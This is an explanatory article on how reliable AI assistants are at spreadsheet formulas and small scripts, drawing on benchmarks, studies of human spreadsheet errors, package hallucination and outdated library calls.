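# How reliable AI assistants are at spreadsheet formulas and similar small technical tasks, and why benchmark rankings can mislead

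## What does it mean for an assistant to be reliable at spreadsheet formulas?

An AI assistant is a product that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. People use assistants for essays and legal questions, and also for small technical jobs such as writing a formula that totals sales by region, fixing a lookup that stopped working, or writing a ten-line script to rename some files. Public rankings order models by the test scores their makers publish or by users' votes, but users often report that the top-ranked model is not the one they can depend on for these small jobs. To judge that complaint, readers need to know a little about how spreadsheet formulas work and how often people get them wrong on their own.

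### Cells, formulas and dollar signs

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells. Microsoft Excel names each cell by its column letter and row number, so B2 is the cell where column B meets row 2. A colon marks a range, so A10:A20 covers eleven cells. A cell holds either a constant, which is a number or text that somebody typed in, or a formula, which begins with an equals sign and computes a value. Formulas can call built-in functions such as SUM and AVERAGE, and they can refer to other cells. Microsoft's *overview of formulas in excel* recommends cell references over numbers written into the formula, because the result of `=30+70+110` changes only when somebody edits the formula. By default, Excel recalculates a formula whenever the cells it depends on change, according to Microsoft's *Change formula recalculation, iteration, or precision in Excel*.

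People usually write one formula and copy it to other cells, and its relative references shift as it moves. If D4 contains `=B4*C4`, a copy in D5 reads `=B5*C5`. A dollar sign before the column letter or row number keeps that part fixed. When a formula is copied two cells down and two to the right, the relative reference `A1` becomes `C3`, the mixed references `$A1` and `A$1` become `$A3` and `C$1`, and the absolute reference `$A$1` stays the same. These rules are easy to mix up. Microsoft's *Switch between relative, absolute, and mixed references* has all of these cases right, but it describes the copy from D4 to D5 as a shift of one column to the right, when the formula has moved one row down.

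### A small sales workbook

Take a workbook with 500 sales in it, one per row, in rows 2 to 501. Column A holds the month as a number, column B the region and column C the amount. To the right is a summary grid, still empty, with the regions down column F from F2 and the months 1 to 12 across row 1 from G1. Each cell of the grid should show what one region sold in one month. With four regions that makes 48 totals, and a single formula in G2, copied across and down, produces all of them:

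`=SUMIFS($C$2:$C$501,$B$2:$B$501,$F2,$A$2:$A$501,G$1)`

SUMIFS adds up the numbers in one range, but only from the rows that meet every condition. The table shows what each part of the formula does and what it becomes when you copy the formula three columns to the right and two rows down, to J4.

| Part in G2 | What it supplies | In J4 |
|---|---|---|
| `$C$2:$C$501` | the amounts to add | `$C$2:$C$501` |
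| `$B$2:$B$501` | the regions to search | `$B$2:$B$501` |
| `$F2` | the region to match | `$F4` |
| `$A$2:$A$501` | the months to search | `$A$2:$A$501` |
| `G$1` | the month to match | `J$1` |

The three long ranges have dollar signs throughout because the sales data stay in the same place when the formula is copied. `$F2` must always refer to column F, but its row has to change as the formula is copied down. `G$1` must always refer to row 1, but its column has to change as the formula is copied across. So J4 adds the month 4 amounts for the region named in F4. The range to add comes first in SUMIFS but third in the older SUMIF, which Microsoft's *SUMIFS function* calls a common source of problems. The ranges in SUMIFS must also be the same size.

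### Three ways to get help

The oldest way to get a formula from an assistant is through a chat window. The user describes the columns, the assistant replies with a formula, and the user pastes it into cell G2 and copies it to other cells. The assistant knows only what the user has typed or uploaded about the workbook, so it may guess where the data begin if the user doesn't specify.

A second kind of assistant sits inside the spreadsheet program. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* describes three modes. The default mode edits the workbook directly, using Excel's own formulas and tables. Another draws up a plan for approval first, and the third answers only in the chat pane. The product is separate from the model, since users can have either OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models do the editing, according to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* The same page tells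 users to "review, edit, and verify anything Copilot creates" and advises against using it for decisions in finance, a common use of Excel. *Copilot dans Excel* (Grumiaux, December 2026) reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had admitted that AI models had not been good enough for Copilot to do really complex work in Excel.

The third route is an agent, an assistant that receives the file and works on it over many steps with its own tools. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a typical set-up, in which agents have a command line, the Python library openpyxl for reading and writing workbook files, and the free office suite LibreOffice for recalculating the formulas. Each attempt can last up to an hour. The boundaries between these routes are fading. In November 2026, Microsoft built the Office programs into Copilot itself (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft launches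 Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*). The difference that matters for reliability is probably who puts the formula in the cell, because a user who pastes a formula at least sees it briefly, while an agent can fill all 48 cells before anyone has read one.

### A formula or a number

Whichever route the user takes, G2 can end up holding either the formula, which Excel calculates, or a constant that the model produced itself, such as 48210. Both may show the same total at first, but if somebody later corrects an amount in column C, the formula updates and the constant stays at 48210. Anyone who opens the file can also read the formula to see which rows it covers, whereas the constant doesn't show where it came from. An agent can also write a script that adds the sales exactly but enters the totals as plain numbers, which are correct until the data change.

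For about a year, Excel had a COPILOT function, announced in August 2025, that sent a request to a language model from inside a cell and displayed the reply there. It looked like a formula, but Excel did not calculate the answer. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* told users to avoid it for numerical calculations and use ordinary functions such as SUM, and warned that results could change over time even with the same inputs. Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* reports that `=COPILOT("sum the numbers above")` returned 15, which was wrong, and that adding the word "all" produced a different wrong answer. Office Watch found it hard to see where the 15 came from, but Microsoft's documentation suggests an explanation. The function passed the model only the text of the request and any cells listed in it. This request listed none, so the model very likely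 had no numbers to add and made up an answer. The failure is therefore poor evidence about how well models add, but it is a good reason not to use them inside cells to do so.

The function never left preview, as TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* noted. Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) set its retirement for September 14, 2026, and pointed users to the chat pane instead. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* objected that a chat answer is no replacement, because a formula stays in the workbook and recalculates, while a person has to read a chat answer, judge it and paste it in. That is a real loss for sorting customer comments into categories, but for the sales grid, a user can ask the assistant for a SUMIFS formula and let Excel do the adding.

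People put constants where formulas belong even when they don't use AI. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who has spent decades collecting research on spreadsheet errors, calls typing a number over a formula "hardwiring." *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites a survey of an Australian mining company that found hardwiring in about 30% of the spreadsheets.

### Capability and reliability

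Suppose a user asks an assistant for the G2 formula twenty times, each time in a fresh chat, and gets a correct one sixteen times. The assistant is capable of the task but not fully reliable at it, because one request in five gives a wrong grid. Reliability means how dependably the assistant gets the task right when the user repeats the request, words it differently, or has data that start in row 5 instead of row 2. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) starts from a narrower idea, that a reliable agent produces similar results under identical conditions, and separates consistency of outcome from consistency in the steps an agent takes and in what they cost. Consistency alone isn't enough for a spreadsheet user, because an assistant could consistently omit the same dollar sign.

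A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used by researchers to compare models. The request for the sales grid could be one such task, scored against the 48 correct totals. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. *GDP.xlsx* comes with both. Its benchmark has 70 requests about realistic workbooks, and an answer passes only if it meets every condition listed for that request. On its public leaderboard, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts. The professionals who wrote the tasks started from work that AI models had already got wrong, so this figure doesn't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use.

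Errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A loud error is visible in the sheet. If somebody deletes column C, every cell of the grid shows #REF!, and if one range in the formula is a row shorter than the others, Excel returns #VALUE!. A silent error gives a wrong result that looks normal, as when the ranges stop at row 401 and leave out a fifth of the sales. A zero can be ambiguous, because SUMIFS returns 0 both when it finds no matching rows and when a region sold nothing in March. Silent errors also occur in written answers. In a property workbook from the benchmark by Garre and colleagues, the model Muse Spark 1.3 left out three tenancies that qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early, a detail recorded on a separate tab, and no error message showed that the list was incomplete. For everyday work, an assistant with a few loud failures may well be safer than one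 with fewer failures that are all silent.

### How often people get it wrong

The fair comparison for an assistant is with the person who would otherwise write the formula. In the usual laboratory study, participants build a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer, so that the researchers can find every mistake. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, pooled 14 such studies, with 967 people working alone, and found errors in 3.9% of cells on average. Professional programmers do about as well. In four large collections of industrial data, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines of code had faults. Spreadsheet error rates vary widely between studies. In those that Panko tabulated in 2000, the rate ranged from 1.0% for students working in threes to 21% for a group of experienced developers, though the researchers who measured the 21% looked only at formula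 cells and counted errors before the developers could correct them. Many of the participants were undergraduates, but this may matter less than expected. One experiment found no significant difference in error rates between undergraduates and business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience.

A low error rate per formula can still make an error likely in a whole workbook. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the chance of at least one error among n distinct formulas as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that each formula is wrong and errors are independent. At the human average of 3.9%, that chance is 33% for ten formulas, 63% for 25 and 98% for 100. An assistant that matched this average would therefore probably leave at least one mistake in a workbook that needed 25 distinct formulas.

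The 48 formulas in the sales grid count as one in this calculation. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) explains that Panko and Halverson count a mistake once, in the cell where it first occurs, even if copying repeats it elsewhere. A test that scores every cell separately would count a wrong formula in G2 up to 48 times. Human error rates and assistants' scores can therefore differ a good deal just because of the counting method.

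Workbooks in actual use also often contain errors. In 85 close inspections, most of them by commercial auditors and each taking several days, Panko found that 94% of the spreadsheets had errors. The earlier review found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but most of those came from a single 1992 audit that reported only errors large enough to require extra tax. Among the 54 that auditors examined from 1997 on, 91% had errors. Estimates of the error rate per cell also vary. *Correctness is not enough* gives a range of 0.38% to 2.5% for field audits, while *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports a 2005 tally by Panko that averaged 5.2% over 43 spreadsheets. These audits are old, and firms presumably pay for days of inspection on large or important workbooks, so the 94% should not be read as the rate for all spreadsheets.

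It is much less certain how many of the errors do real damage. Papers in this literature report that about 5% of spreadsheets have "show stopper" errors, sometimes presenting the figure as a finding of field audits. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) traces a figure of that size to Panko's interviews with two spreadsheet auditors and says that hard data are lacking.

Some operations are far riskier than the averages suggest. In an experiment for *Kale* (2026), a spreadsheet system designed to prevent certain kinds of mistake, participants using ordinary Sheets had error rates between 30% and 83% on four of the five risks studied. Those rates are roughly eight to twenty times Panko's average, although the tasks were designed to expose those risks. An assistant that failed on half of such cases might still be no worse than its user.

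People are also poor at finding errors in existing spreadsheets, which is what they have to do when an assistant writes the formulas. Panko reports that across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who inspected a spreadsheet found about 60% of its errors. In one of these experiments, experienced developers searched for 14 errors. Each of the seven hardest was found by fewer than 40% of them, and nobody found all 14. People also underestimate how likely they are to make errors. In an experiment that Panko describes, developers gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. When the class later heard that 14% had made no errors, well over half raised their hands to say they were probably in that group.

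## What mistakes do assistants make in formulas and short scripts?

Anyone who accepts a formula from an assistant has to check it, which is easier when they know what mistakes to look for. Excel shows an error when it can't read or calculate a formula, so most mistakes in the formula language are easy to notice. Mistakes about the data or the request usually produce no error because Excel can't compare the result with what the user wanted.

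The table sorts the common mistakes by cause. It uses the sales workbook, with a sales target for each region added in T2:U5, sorted by region name (East, North, South, West).

| Cause | Example | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function | `=SUMMONTH(C2:C501,3)` | #NAME? (loud) |
| Invented argument | `=SUM(C2:C501,2)`, with the 2 meant as "two decimals" | the total plus 2 (silent) |
| Function missing from the user's version | `=XLOOKUP(F2,T2:T5,U2:U5)` in Excel 2019 | #NAME? (loud) |
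| Separator from another country | `=SUMIFS(C2:C501;B2:B501;F2)` with American settings | Excel refuses the formula (loud) |
| Wrong range | `=SUM(C2:C500)` | a total without the last sale (silent) |
| Missing dollar signs | `=SUMIFS(C$2:C$501,B$2:B$501,$F2,A$2:A$501,G$1)` | zeros once copied to the right (silent) |
| Approximate instead of exact lookup | `=VLOOKUP("Northwest",T2:U5,2)` | North's target (silent) |
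| Numbers stored as text | `=SUM(C2:C501)` after a faulty import | a total without the text amounts (silent) |
| Wrong aggregation | `=SUM(FILTER(C2:C501,B2:B501=F2))` for a region's largest sale | the region's total (silent) |
| Double counting | `=SUM(G2:G6)` when G6 already totals G2:G5 | twice January's sales (silent) |
| Typed-in number | `=G2*0.05` for a 5% commission | right until the rate changes (silent) |
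| Misread request | `=AVERAGEIFS(C2:C501,B2:B501,F2)` for average monthly sales | the average size of one sale (silent) |

Some of these mistakes cause a visible error in some cases and a wrong result without warning in others. Most functions reject an extra argument, but SUM accepts a stray 2 and adds it to the total. The wrong separator nearly always causes an error, since Excel expects commas with American settings and semicolons with German ones. But where the comma is the decimal mark, `=SUM(2,5)` gives 2.5 instead of 7. SUM silently ignores amounts stored as text, whereas a VLOOKUP for the number 3 in a column of text returns #N/A.

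An assistant can also write a formula that hides an error. `=IFERROR(VLOOKUP("Northwest",T2:U5,2,FALSE),0)` looks for an exact match, finds none and displays 0, where the VLOOKUP alone would have shown #N/A. Professional standards encourage something close to this. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) graded workbooks that agents had built for finance tasks, and its criteria treat a bare error code as unprofessional and call for a proper message instead. With a message such as "no target for this region", the reader can still see that the lookup failed, but a 0 looks like a real value.

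### A formula that works only in the first column

The formula for the sales grid had dollar signs before every column letter in its three long ranges. Suppose an assistant leaves those out and offers this for G2:

`=SUMIFS(C$2:C$501,B$2:B$501,$F2,A$2:A$501,G$1)`

In G2 it is right, and it also survives copying down, because the row numbers have their dollar signs. Copied one cell to the right, to H2, it becomes:

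`=SUMIFS(D$2:D$501,C$2:C$501,$F2,B$2:B$501,H$1)`

All three ranges have moved one column to the right. Excel now looks for the region's name among the amounts in column C and for month 2 among the region names in column B. No row can meet those conditions, and column D, the new sum range, is empty, so SUMIFS returns 0 with no error message. The same happens in every column through R, so the four January totals are right and the other 44 cells show 0.

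A user who checks only G2 finds nothing wrong. Eleven columns of zeros are hard to overlook, though, and smaller mistakes with dollar signs can do more harm. Suppose column D holds the cost of each sale, and only the first range lacks the dollar signs on its columns. H2 then shows February's costs under the heading for February's sales. Or suppose the dollar signs are missing from the row numbers, as in `=SUMIFS($C2:$C501,$B2:$B501,$F2,$A2:$A501,G$1)`. By row 5 the ranges have shifted to rows 5 to 504 and skip the first three sales. If one of those sales belongs to the region in F5, that region's total is slightly too low but looks normal.

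An assistant that takes "write a formula for G2" literally can write one that works in G2 but fails when copied to other cells. Yen and colleagues describe the same problem in a price list with an exchange rate in B1. `=B5*B1` converts the first price correctly but gives wrong results when copied to the rows below, because the reference to B1 shifts. They note that a relative reference to B1 is harmless if nobody will copy the formula. A simple automatic check therefore can't determine whether a missing dollar sign is an error, because that depends on how the user will use the formula.

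A language model may not catch a missing dollar sign either. Yen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade workbooks, and tested it by planting errors in correct solutions to seven tasks. It caught all six faulty ranges and all five typed-in values, but neither of the two missing-dollar-sign errors. Two cases are very few, but they give little reason to trust a second assistant with this check.

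Dollar signs keep a cell reference fixed only when a user copies the formula. If a user moves row 2 to row 7 by dragging it, *Kale* notes that Excel changes `$B$2` to `$B$7`, just as it would change a relative reference.

### Most wrong formulas still run

*Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) gives the most detailed count of formula mistakes. Xie labelled the errors in 900 formulas by hand. The formulas came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Xie trained specially for this task, so the results don't describe an assistant that people use at work. For each formula, the model received a small table and a question about it in plain English. Xie's main measure is execution accuracy, the share of formulas that give the same result as the reference formula when both run on the table, even if they are written differently.

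Xie sampled 300 formulas at each of three levels of difficulty. Errors affected 24 of the simple formulas (8.0%), which use one or two functions, 17 of the medium ones (5.7%), which use three or four, and 47 of the complex ones (15.7%), which use five or more. All of the simple and medium formulas ran, as did 97% of the complex ones, so only about nine of the 88 wrong formulas failed to run. The other 79 or so, about nine in ten, produced a normal-looking result.

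The kind of mistake changed with difficulty. In simple formulas, the model often chose the wrong function, such as SUM instead of MAX. In complex ones, the overall structure was usually right but a detail was wrong. Thirteen of the 47 returned the wrong column, and eight had the wrong value or threshold in a filter. One medium formula, for a question about who had won a match, picked the correct row but returned column 2 instead of column 4. Another searched for "0.9 ± 0.1" in a table that had ".9 ± .1", so it found nothing. A reader who checks whether a long formula looks sensible will probably miss such mistakes.

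The data have some oddities. The questions began as database queries that researchers converted for spreadsheets, and one asks for the best top 10 "when there are fewer than 0 wins." Some reference formulas use SUMMARIZE, which is not a worksheet function but part of DAX, the language of Excel's data models. SUMMARIZE ran in Xie's own simulator but would very likely give #NAME? in an ordinary cell, so the share of visible errors could be higher in Excel.

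Xie also put questions from the same collection to four general-purpose models without special training. Of the formulas from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92.4% ran but only 68.2% gave the right result, so about 24% were silently wrong and fewer than 8% failed to run. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, between two thirds and three quarters of the failures were also silent. The share of failures that are silent is more informative than the failure rates, which are a poor guide to everyday use because these models are old and had no chance to learn the collection's peculiar conventions.

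An assistant repairing a broken formula can remove the error code but leave a wrong result. In *Benchmark Dataset Generation and Evaluation for Excel Formula Repair with LLMs*, Singha, Boateng and colleagues (2025) tested models on 59 broken formulas from the MrExcel forum, each of which produced a code such as #N/A or #VALUE!. They gave each model the formula, the error, the user's question, the column headers and a few sample rows. The best model, GPT-4.1, wrote a repair with valid syntax 98% of the time, but only 65% of its repairs ran without an error, and 41% matched the correct result. The other 24% that ran replaced the error code with a wrong result. That arguably leaves the user worse off, since the original formula at least showed that something was wrong.

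The forum cases were hard, often with one function nested inside another. Singha and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 618 easier examples. On these, 96% of GPT-4.1's repairs ran and 80% were right, so repairs that ran but were wrong were still four times as common as repairs that didn't run.

### Formulas that Excel rejects

Obvious failures become more common when a user asks for one long formula built from newer functions. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) gave about twenty models and assistants nine tasks, which he calls FLARE, with one attempt each and no follow-up questions. One task was to write a single formula that takes two cells full of names, removes duplicates, sorts the names and rewrites them as "Lastname, Firstname."

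Three of the 17 formulas in his results worked, and at least eight failed with a visible error. GPT-4o's formula returned #NAME?, and Excel rejected the formulas from Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 because a function had too few arguments. Most of the others left the names in the wrong order or kept a duplicate. Cohere's formula used JOIN, which exists in Google Sheets but not in Excel, where the equivalent is TEXTJOIN. Many "invented" functions are probably also real functions from another program.

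A #NAME? error can mean either that a function doesn't exist or that the user's copy of Excel is too old to have it. In one of Xie's examples, the reference formula for finding the highest sales among premium products uses MAXIFS, which arrived with Excel 2019 and produces an error in older versions. Before its final training, the model wrote `MAX(IF(G2:G6="Premium",F2:F6))`, which works in older versions if the user enters it with Ctrl+Shift+Enter. Pressing Enter alone in those versions can give a wrong number. An assistant that avoids new functions for compatibility can therefore leave the user with an unnoticed wrong answer instead of a visible error.

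### Wages counted twice

Thorne ran a smaller experiment two years earlier, and one task appears in both. In *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation* (Thorne, 2023), ChatGPT 4 had to price a garden wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. Granite costs £5 per cubic foot. Two people each work three eight-hour days at £5 an hour, plus a 20% bonus, and the bid adds 30% profit. The granite comes to £1,200 and the wages to £288, so the correct bid is £1,934.40.

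ChatGPT's first formula for granite was `(20*6*2)*5*2*3*1.2*1.3`. It left out the hours and the hourly wage, and multiplied the price of the stone by the number of workers and days. The result is £11,232. Thorne then explained how to calculate the wages, and ChatGPT wrote a correct formula for that part. When he asked for a single formula again, ChatGPT included the missing numbers but still multiplied where it should have added. That formula gives £449,280 for the wall.

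By 2025, 16 of the 20 models in Thorne's results gave the exact bid. Of the other four, Mistral and an older GPT-4 both bid £2,683.20. Subtracting the profit margin and the granite leaves £864 for wages, exactly three times the correct amount. Gemini 2.0 Flash bid £2,308.80, which leaves £576, exactly double. Meta AI's bid for a brick wall also fits doubled wages. All four probably multiplied by the number of days or workers a second time. These errors are much harder to notice than a bid of £449,280, because a bid that is 19% or 39% too high looks like an ordinary quotation.

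Double counting is common enough for *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) to include it among ten types of error in its debugging tasks.

### Right numbers from wrong formulas

Some mistakes don't show in the results at first. Yen and colleagues, who had finance professionals inspect agents' workbooks, report that ChatGPT Pro and the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT tended to type in values where formulas belonged. The values were usually correct, so the agents had evidently done the arithmetic outside the workbook. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude filled the output columns with correct numbers but no formulas.

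Typed-in numbers can also sit inside a formula. In another example from the same paper, `=IF(B9>4,2%,IF(B9>3,1%,0%))` sets an interest surcharge. The formula is correct, but a reader can't see where the 2% comes from. A labelled cell for each rate would show that.

Ranges can go wrong in the same delayed way. In an example from Yen and colleagues, a total covers three salespeople in rows 5 to 7, so when someone adds a fourth in row 8, the total leaves out her $6,700. If the data are in an Excel table, a formula can refer to the column by name, and its range grows with the data. In a real attempt, the web version of Claude wrote a formula that should have added up a company's last four quarters but was off by one quarter. The quarters were so similar that the answer still matched the expected one. A test that compared only the final numbers would have passed the formula, although the next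 quarter's figures might have exposed the error.

### A correct formula for a different question

Assistants also misread requests. *Alpha Excel Benchmark* (2025) found misunderstood context in every category of task. These mistakes are hard to count because someone first has to decide what the request meant.

Thorne's FLARE shows how hard that is. In one task, models had to calculate monthly interest by the "bank method," and Thorne marked four of 18 answers as correct. But his paper defines the method in two ways. Both use a 360-day year, but one gives every month 30 days and the other uses the actual number of days in the month. On a loan of £100,000 at 6%, the interest for March is £500 by the first definition and £516.67 by the second. Thorne accepted Claude's formula, which used 31 days, and also formulas with DAYS360, a function that treats every month as 30 days. Yet he rejected the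 answers of five models that divided the annual rate by 12, which gives the same result as 30 days out of 360. Several of the 14 failures may therefore be disagreements about the definition, and a user who asks for "bank interest" without defining it risks getting a formula based on a different definition from the one they had in mind.

The rolling-average task has a similar problem. Thorne marked `=AVERAGE(A1:C1)`, copied across ten values, as wrong because the last copies extend past the data and average only two numbers or one. But a user who stops after the eighth copy gets eight correct averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed under both the right and the wrong answers for this task. Its overall score, the highest, is 0.667 in the results table and 0.636 in the text. FLARE is therefore more useful as a collection of failures than as a ranking. Thorne told the accountants' institute ICAEW that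 performance was "very fractured across different tasks" (*The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets*, 2025), a finding that doesn't depend on the exact scores.

Two more of his tasks tested whether assistants can find other people's mistakes. In a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, Copilot found four and GPT-4o mini found two. Many models missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. The second task had four faulty formulas for classifying triangles, with one point for finding each error and another for fixing it. The best model scored three points out of eight, and no model noticed that two of the formulas returned the wrong side of the triangle. A second assistant may catch an error that the first missed, but in 2025, at least, its approval was weak evidence that the work was correct.

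### Queries that run and return the wrong data

Errors in short scripts can also be loud or silent. SQL, the language for querying databases, is the most similar to spreadsheet formulas. *TAHOE* (2026) separates queries that the database rejects from queries that run but return the wrong data. Its example of the second kind uses `LIMIT 1`. Suppose a user asks which region sold the most, and the assistant sorts the regions by sales and adds `LIMIT 1`. If two regions tie for first, the query returns only one of them.

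*TAHOE* notes that the database can confirm an error of the first kind, but finding one of the second kind requires a known answer or a person to check. SQL queries can also double-count. If a query joins sales to a list of managers and one region has two managers, the total counts each sale in that region twice.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) describes a study in which Shen and colleagues examined 4,602 wrong queries from four systems. Choosing the wrong tables or columns caused over 80% of the cases where a query failed to run. In BIRD, one of the study's two sets of test questions, misreading the question or the database accounted for 36.1% of all errors.

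*PV-SQL* (2026) reports a considerably larger share of misreadings. It used GPT-4o to sort the failures of six models on BIRD into misread questions, misread databases and faults in putting the query together. About two thirds were misreadings, and the other 33.9% were faults in putting the query together. A manual check of 100 cases found the sorting 88% accurate. The two studies defined their categories differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that a user can prevent a good share of errors by giving the assistant the actual column names and a few rows of data.

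### Invented packages

Python scripts often rely on packages, which are collections of ready-made code that users download from a public registry. Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often five models did this: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each received about 40,000 programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript. Churilov looked up every package name in the live registries and counted it as invented only if two separate methods found nothing on two different days.

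Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented package. Every model invented packages more often in Python (4.4% to 6.0%) than in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%). Questions written by a language model led to more invented names than real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, so the way people ask also affects the error rate. The five models had 104 invented names in common. More than half of these differ from a real package name by a single character, which makes them hard to recognise by eye.

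Earlier versions of the paper gave higher rates because they also counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. For instance, `import cv2` needs the package opencv-python. When Churilov removed such cases and other false alarms, the rates fell by about a fifth.

An invented package usually causes a visible error, because the installation fails. If somebody has registered the name, the installation can succeed and the user sees no error. Attackers can register such names deliberately, which is known as slopsquatting. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had appeared in a registry within roughly six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. A user should therefore look up an unfamiliar package before installing it. Many small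 scripts, such as one that renames files, need no extra packages, and asking the assistant to use only Python's standard library largely avoids the risk.

### Outdated interfaces

Even if a package exists, its functions may have changed since the model was trained. In pandas, a popular Python library for tables, `df.append(row)` used to add a row to a table. Version 2 removed it, so a script that calls it now stops with an error. Libraries usually mark a function as deprecated for some time before removing it. The old call still works during that time, perhaps with a warning, so a script can run at first and then fail months later after an update.

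The measured rates are high, but they come mostly from old models. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that 37.4% of GPT-3.5's predicted calls were deprecated. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports a range of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries, from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues. It also cites GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark for writing code that works with a particular version of a library, on which the best models tested succeeded 48% to 51% of the time. A model has no way to determine which version a user has unless someone states it or the model can check. Stating the version in the request takes little effort, as with Excel.

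### Unhandled edge cases

*PROBE* (2026) tested models on writing code from descriptions and found that they still made very basic mistakes and frequently failed to handle edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as an empty cell, a duplicate or the last row of a file. Their code was also generally shorter and less complex than code written by people, perhaps partly because it contained fewer checks. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) names a missing check for empty values as a recurring fault.

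*Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) describes a mistake that spreadsheet users could easily encounter. An agent had to delete every column with "description" in its header. Its Python script went through the columns from left to right, deleting matches as it went. But when the script deletes column 3, the old column 4 becomes column 3, and the script skips it by moving on to the new column 4. If two matching columns are adjacent, the second is not deleted. The script finishes without an error, and it would have worked on a sheet where the matching columns were not adjacent. Going from right to left avoids the problem.

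A script that renames files can destroy data if it gives two of them the same new name. Python's `os.rename` stops with an error on Windows, but on a Mac or Linux it replaces the first file with the second and shows no message. A test on three files that each get a different new name wouldn't reveal this.

Researchers have done much less to measure assistants' mistakes in VBA, the older programming language built into Excel, and in regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text. Thorne lists VBA among the areas that FLARE left out. The typical mistakes are still familiar. A VBA macro that stores a row number as an `Integer` stops with a visible overflow error after row 32,767. `On Error Resume Next`, a line that makes VBA skip any statement that fails, can make nearly every visible error in a macro silent. Errors in regular expressions are mostly silent, because a pattern that matches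 the wrong text is still a valid pattern. For example, a script that searches for a year with `\d{4}`, meaning any four digits, finds 2041 in a file called `invoice_20418_2026`.

### Mistakes that newer models have mostly stopped making

Models have improved most clearly at basic arithmetic and syntax. Most models in FLARE solved the wall problem that ChatGPT 4 had failed in 2023, and by 2025 the largest models almost always wrote repairs that were at least valid formulas. In Singha and colleagues' forum cases, 98% of GPT-4.1's repairs had valid syntax, compared with 67% for the much weaker Mistral. Models have also become much better at writing working code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in Python projects, had reached 97% by September 2026. FLARE tested models from early 2025 or before, so current models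 would almost certainly fail its tasks less often.

Open models, which used to invent packages far more often than commercial ones, have improved more. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that open models invented packages at an average rate of 21.7%, compared with 5.2% for commercial models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, had a rate of 4.8%, so that gap has closed. Commercial models have hardly improved. Their lowest rate was 3.59% in 2024, for GPT-4 Turbo, and 3.63% in Churilov's test. His models were not the strongest available in 2026, and he ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting, so the newest assistants may do better, especially if they can search the package registry before they answer.

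The agents that Yen and colleagues examined in 2026 still typed values in directly and used ranges that were off by one. Every number on the sheet can be correct when the user first looks at it despite these mistakes, so both the user and a test that checks only the results can easily miss them.

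## How well do assistants score on spreadsheet tests?

WPS AI, the assistant in the Chinese office suite WPS, scored 73.46% in June 2026 and 98.25% in July (紫牛新闻, *WPS Comate亮相2026 WAIC，行业首个“企业大脑”交付落地*, 2026), then 50.86% in September (张, *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？*, 2026), all on tests from the SpreadsheetBench family. The assistant may have changed over the summer, but the tasks changed much more. The June and July tasks were questions from an Excel forum, which often need only one formula. Each September task involved changing hundreds of cells on average in a business workbook, and a single wrong cell was usually enough to fail the task.

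### Questions from Excel forums

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 912 tasks built from forum questions. In one task, the assistant has to extract a certain part of the text in each cell of a column and put the answers in B3 to B14. The tasks come with 2,729 workbooks, about three per task, so a solution has to work on more than one set of data. If the sales grid were a task, a SUMIFS formula would still give the right totals in a second workbook with different sales, but 48 typed-in numbers would not. The score is pass@1, the average share of single attempts that succeed.

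On the full set of 912 tasks, assistants have only recently outscored people. Google announced a score of 70.48% for Gemini in Sheets, which it described as close to the ability of human experts. On June 16, 2026, WPS AI took the lead with 73.46%, which 新浪网's *WPS AI表格Agent登顶国际榜单,首次超越人类专家水平* (2026) reported as the first score above the human level. The human baseline must lie between those two figures, so the experts failed more than a quarter of the tasks. That is a high failure rate for forum questions, and some of it probably reflects unclear questions or errors in the reference answers used for grading.

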